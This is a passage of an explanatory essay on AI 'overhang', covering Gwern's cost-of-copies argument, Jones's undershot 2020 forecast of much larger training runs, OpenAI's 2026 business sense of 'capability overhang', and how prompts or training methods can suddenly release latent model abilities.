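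Another commenter asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, hadn't already trained such a model. Gwern answered that Google's researchers did not believe in the scaling hypothesis as OpenAI's did, and that competitors could find the money but lacked "the courage of their convictions". Someone else pointed out how slowly carmakers had moved to electric cars, although the idea had been obvious for years. If competitors were held back by doubts about scaling, there was no particular reason to expect them to change their minds within months.

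### Gwern's neural net overhang

In the same comments, Gwern described a "neural net overhang", in which training a powerful network takes millions of times more computation than running it. Anyone with enough hardware to train one therefore already has enough to run a very large number of copies.

Training GPT-3 took about six operations per parameter per token, and running it takes about two. Training on 300 billion tokens therefore used as much computation as running the model on 900 billion. If the training took a month, the same machines could afterwards process about 350,000 tokens a second, enough to run 35,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time. At Jones's figure of 500 pages per dollar, the $5 million spent on training would have bought 2.5 billion pages.

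This changes the older argument about hardware. Sandberg assumed that if computing power was the limit, the makers of the first human-level AI would have little left over to run copies. AI Impacts assumed that an expensive AI would stay rare. With neural networks, computing power limits training, so even the most expensive model its makers can afford to train can be cheap to copy and run.

One commenter found GPT-3's training cost reassuring, since a model that expensive to train can't quickly retrain itself. Gwern replied that it didn't need to: "You can 'train' GPT-3 without even any gradient steps—just examples." (A gradient step is one update of the weights.) The owner pays the high training cost once and can then reuse the model everywhere for very little. Gwern added that other gains can come quickly too, because light training can adapt the model to related tasks, a smaller network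 can be trained to imitate it at perhaps a hundredth of the cost, and the experience makes the next model cheaper to build.

This is the most direct link between GPT-3's few-shot results and any kind of overhang. Set out as premises, it comes to this:

1. A finished model costs far less to run than it did to train.
2. Its owner can therefore run many copies on the machines that trained it.
3. People can turn the copies to new tasks with examples alone.
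4. Larger models will do more tasks, and do them better.

None of these requires the few-shot gap to widen with size. The first two are about costs. The third requires good few-shot scores, but a model that scored just as well without examples would have no gap and be even easier to put to new uses. The fourth requires few-shot scores to rise with size, which they mostly did. On TriviaQA, the largest GPT-3 model had a smaller gap than the next-largest but a higher few-shot score, which made it the better choice for answering trivia questions.

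A widening gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores would be only indirect evidence for the stronger claim that larger models will learn kinds of work their training never covered, because the gap can also widen if larger models recognise familiar tasks more quickly. Tasks with arbitrary labels or invented rules test the claim more directly.

When a model of any size does much better with examples than without them, people who give no examples leave a lot of its ability unused. If this gap widened with every new model, they would leave more unused each time. But among recent instruction-tuned models, the strongest often gain the least from examples, so this source of unused ability has probably shrunk.

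### What happened to the forecast

Nine months after the post, a commenter pointed out that nobody had publicly announced anything using close to 100 times GPT-3's computation. Jones agreed. He now considered his post "pretty 'shrill'" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He still thought there was a substantial chance of something ten times larger within 18 months, but that a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely.

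He blamed the mistake on assuming other people had reacted to GPT-3 much as he had. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still believed companies could afford vastly larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets was evidently much harder than he had thought. He added that he was "not unhappy about this".

Later training runs show how far off the timing was. Google's PaLM, published in April 2022 and trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, was the first model to come near ten times GPT-3's computation. The other multiples in the table use estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train AI models.

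| Model | Released | Multiple of GPT-3's computation | Years after Jones's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | 8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 67 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 160 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 120 | 4.0 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 1,500 | 4.6 |

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra was probably the first model trained with more than 100 times GPT-3's compute, but Epoch AI rates its estimates for Gemini and GPT-4 as low-precision. If the GPT-4 estimate is a third below the true value, GPT-4 was first. The earliest model with a high-precision estimate above that threshold is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Companies start these projects well before they release the models, so the delay was somewhat shorter than the table suggests, though it still lasted years.

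Spending had slowed around the time Jones wrote. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the computation used in the largest training runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. A run 100 times the size of GPT-3's would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, roughly what Jones had estimated.

Training computation grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in line with the long-run growth of four to five times a year that Epoch AI found for frontier models. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about three years. Jones was therefore right that companies could afford much larger models and would eventually pay for them. But if the supposed overhang disappeared at the ordinary rate of growth, it did not produce the sudden advance that makes an overhang worrying.

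Gwern's explanation fits this fairly well, since Google's laboratories changed their minds after more results. When asked about the laboratories in 2022, he wrote that both had "moved enormously towards scaling" since May 2020.

### Ability that customers do not use

Jones and Gwern were writing about models that companies might build and copies they might run, but readers soon applied the word "overhang" more broadly. One commenter under Jones's post suggested an architecture overhang and an inference overhang, and admitted to "seeing overhangs everywhere". Gwern's 2020 remarks about prompting also included the idea that a finished model has abilities nobody has yet found, but he used "neural net overhang" for the cost of running copies.

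By early 2026, "capability overhang" had become a business term. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defined it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI reported that the typical power user of ChatGPT used seven times as much computation as the typical user, and applied the most advanced features to a wider range of tasks. It wanted to close the gap by providing better information about AI's economic effects, wider access and more adaptable products.

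The company repeated the phrase in several places that month. According to Fortune (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the concept had kept coming up at the World Economic Forum in Davos. OpenAI's report to governments, *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), argued that the largest economic gains from steam engines and semiconductors came from widespread everyday use, not from invention alone. Simo's *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* presented OpenAI's product plans as a way to address the overhang.

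OpenAI's overhang differs from latent ability. Suppose a model drafts contracts well whenever anyone asks it to, but only one law firm in ten has bought it. OpenAI would call this a large overhang, although the model has no latent ability at contracts. Now suppose every firm uses the model daily, but a prompt that nobody has tried would halve its errors. The model then has a latent ability. A company can reduce OpenAI's overhang with sales and training courses, but finding a latent ability takes research, and nobody knows in advance how large it is.

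The figure for power users does not measure either kind well. People may use seven times as much computation because their work is harder, or because they waste more of it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in people using its product more. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the sceptical analyst Benedict Evans noted that 80 percent of users might be turning to the product a couple of times a week at most. If they can't think of anything to do with it on an average day, he wrote, it hasn't changed their lives. The models' abilities may then not be very useful to most people, in which case there is little untapped value.

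On LessWrong, "overhang" has stayed closer to Jones's use. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a post from December 2025, links back to his post. Safety testers such as METR are also concerned with unused ability, but they usually discuss it as a problem of elicitation because they need to know how much a determined user could get out of a model.

### Sudden or gradual release

An overhang of ability is dangerous if a method can release a lot of it before anyone has prepared. Prompts can do this fastest, because a prompt is only a few words of text, and once someone publishes it, anyone can use it the same day with every copy of the model. Adding "Let's think step by step" more than quadrupled text-davinci-002's score on one set of word problems, so a safety test run before anyone had tried that prompt would have badly understated what the model could do. A jump of that size on some step of a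 cyberattack would be harmful.

Training methods can also produce a jump. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that the techniques behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining computation. In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of further training needed only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of further training. Training computation usually grows four to five times a year, so a tenfold saving equals about a year and a half of progress. How much of the jump came from abilities the base models already had is disputed, and outsiders cannot tell from the jump alone.

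The same history also supports the milder view, since the saving was large but took months of expensive work to achieve. OpenAI could not simply apply the new techniques to its largest model, because they required extensive testing, which takes time and computation, and high-quality training data that people had to design and collect. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore used them on a smaller model, as far as time and data allowed, and released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost a year after the techniques appeared.

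An older argument is that overhangs tend to be used up before they become dangerous. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that a human-level AI might improve very quickly by buying more hardware or reading the whole internet. A participant in an online reading group, whose notes and discussion appear in *Superintelligence 6*, asked why such an AI would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers use whatever helps as soon as it helps, so little should be left by the time AI reaches human level. GPT-3 fits this objection well, since it had trained on a large part of the web but still could not reverse the letters of a word.

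Another participant replied that an AI might gain the ability to use a resource suddenly. Perhaps systems below a certain level can't learn from reading at all. But the same participant admitted that the sudden gain would then need an explanation that doesn't rely on the overhang. GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning is a partial example. Worked solutions didn't help the smaller models but helped the largest a lot, so nobody could have exploited the method earlier. As with GPT-3's other jumps, though, models of intermediate size might have shown a gradual rise.

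The danger of an ability overhang depends largely on the resources needed to bring out the latent abilities. Reinforcement learning on a large model requires money, data and many chips, so the few companies that have these resources see the new abilities first and can test them before release. When a prompt or a simple fine-tuning recipe is enough, nobody gets that warning, particularly if the model's weights are public. Both kinds of method have brought out new abilities since 2020, though the simpler ones have mostly produced their largest gains on narrow kinds of task.

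In 2010, Sandberg considered two ways to deal with a hardware overhang. Researchers could try to solve the software problem while computers were still slow, or society could slow the improvement of computers. He thought both would be very hard. An overhang of ability is easier to reduce, because researchers can look for better methods as soon as a model exists and tell its developer what they find. If they also publish the methods, later tests will be more accurate, but people who want to misuse the model will have the methods too.
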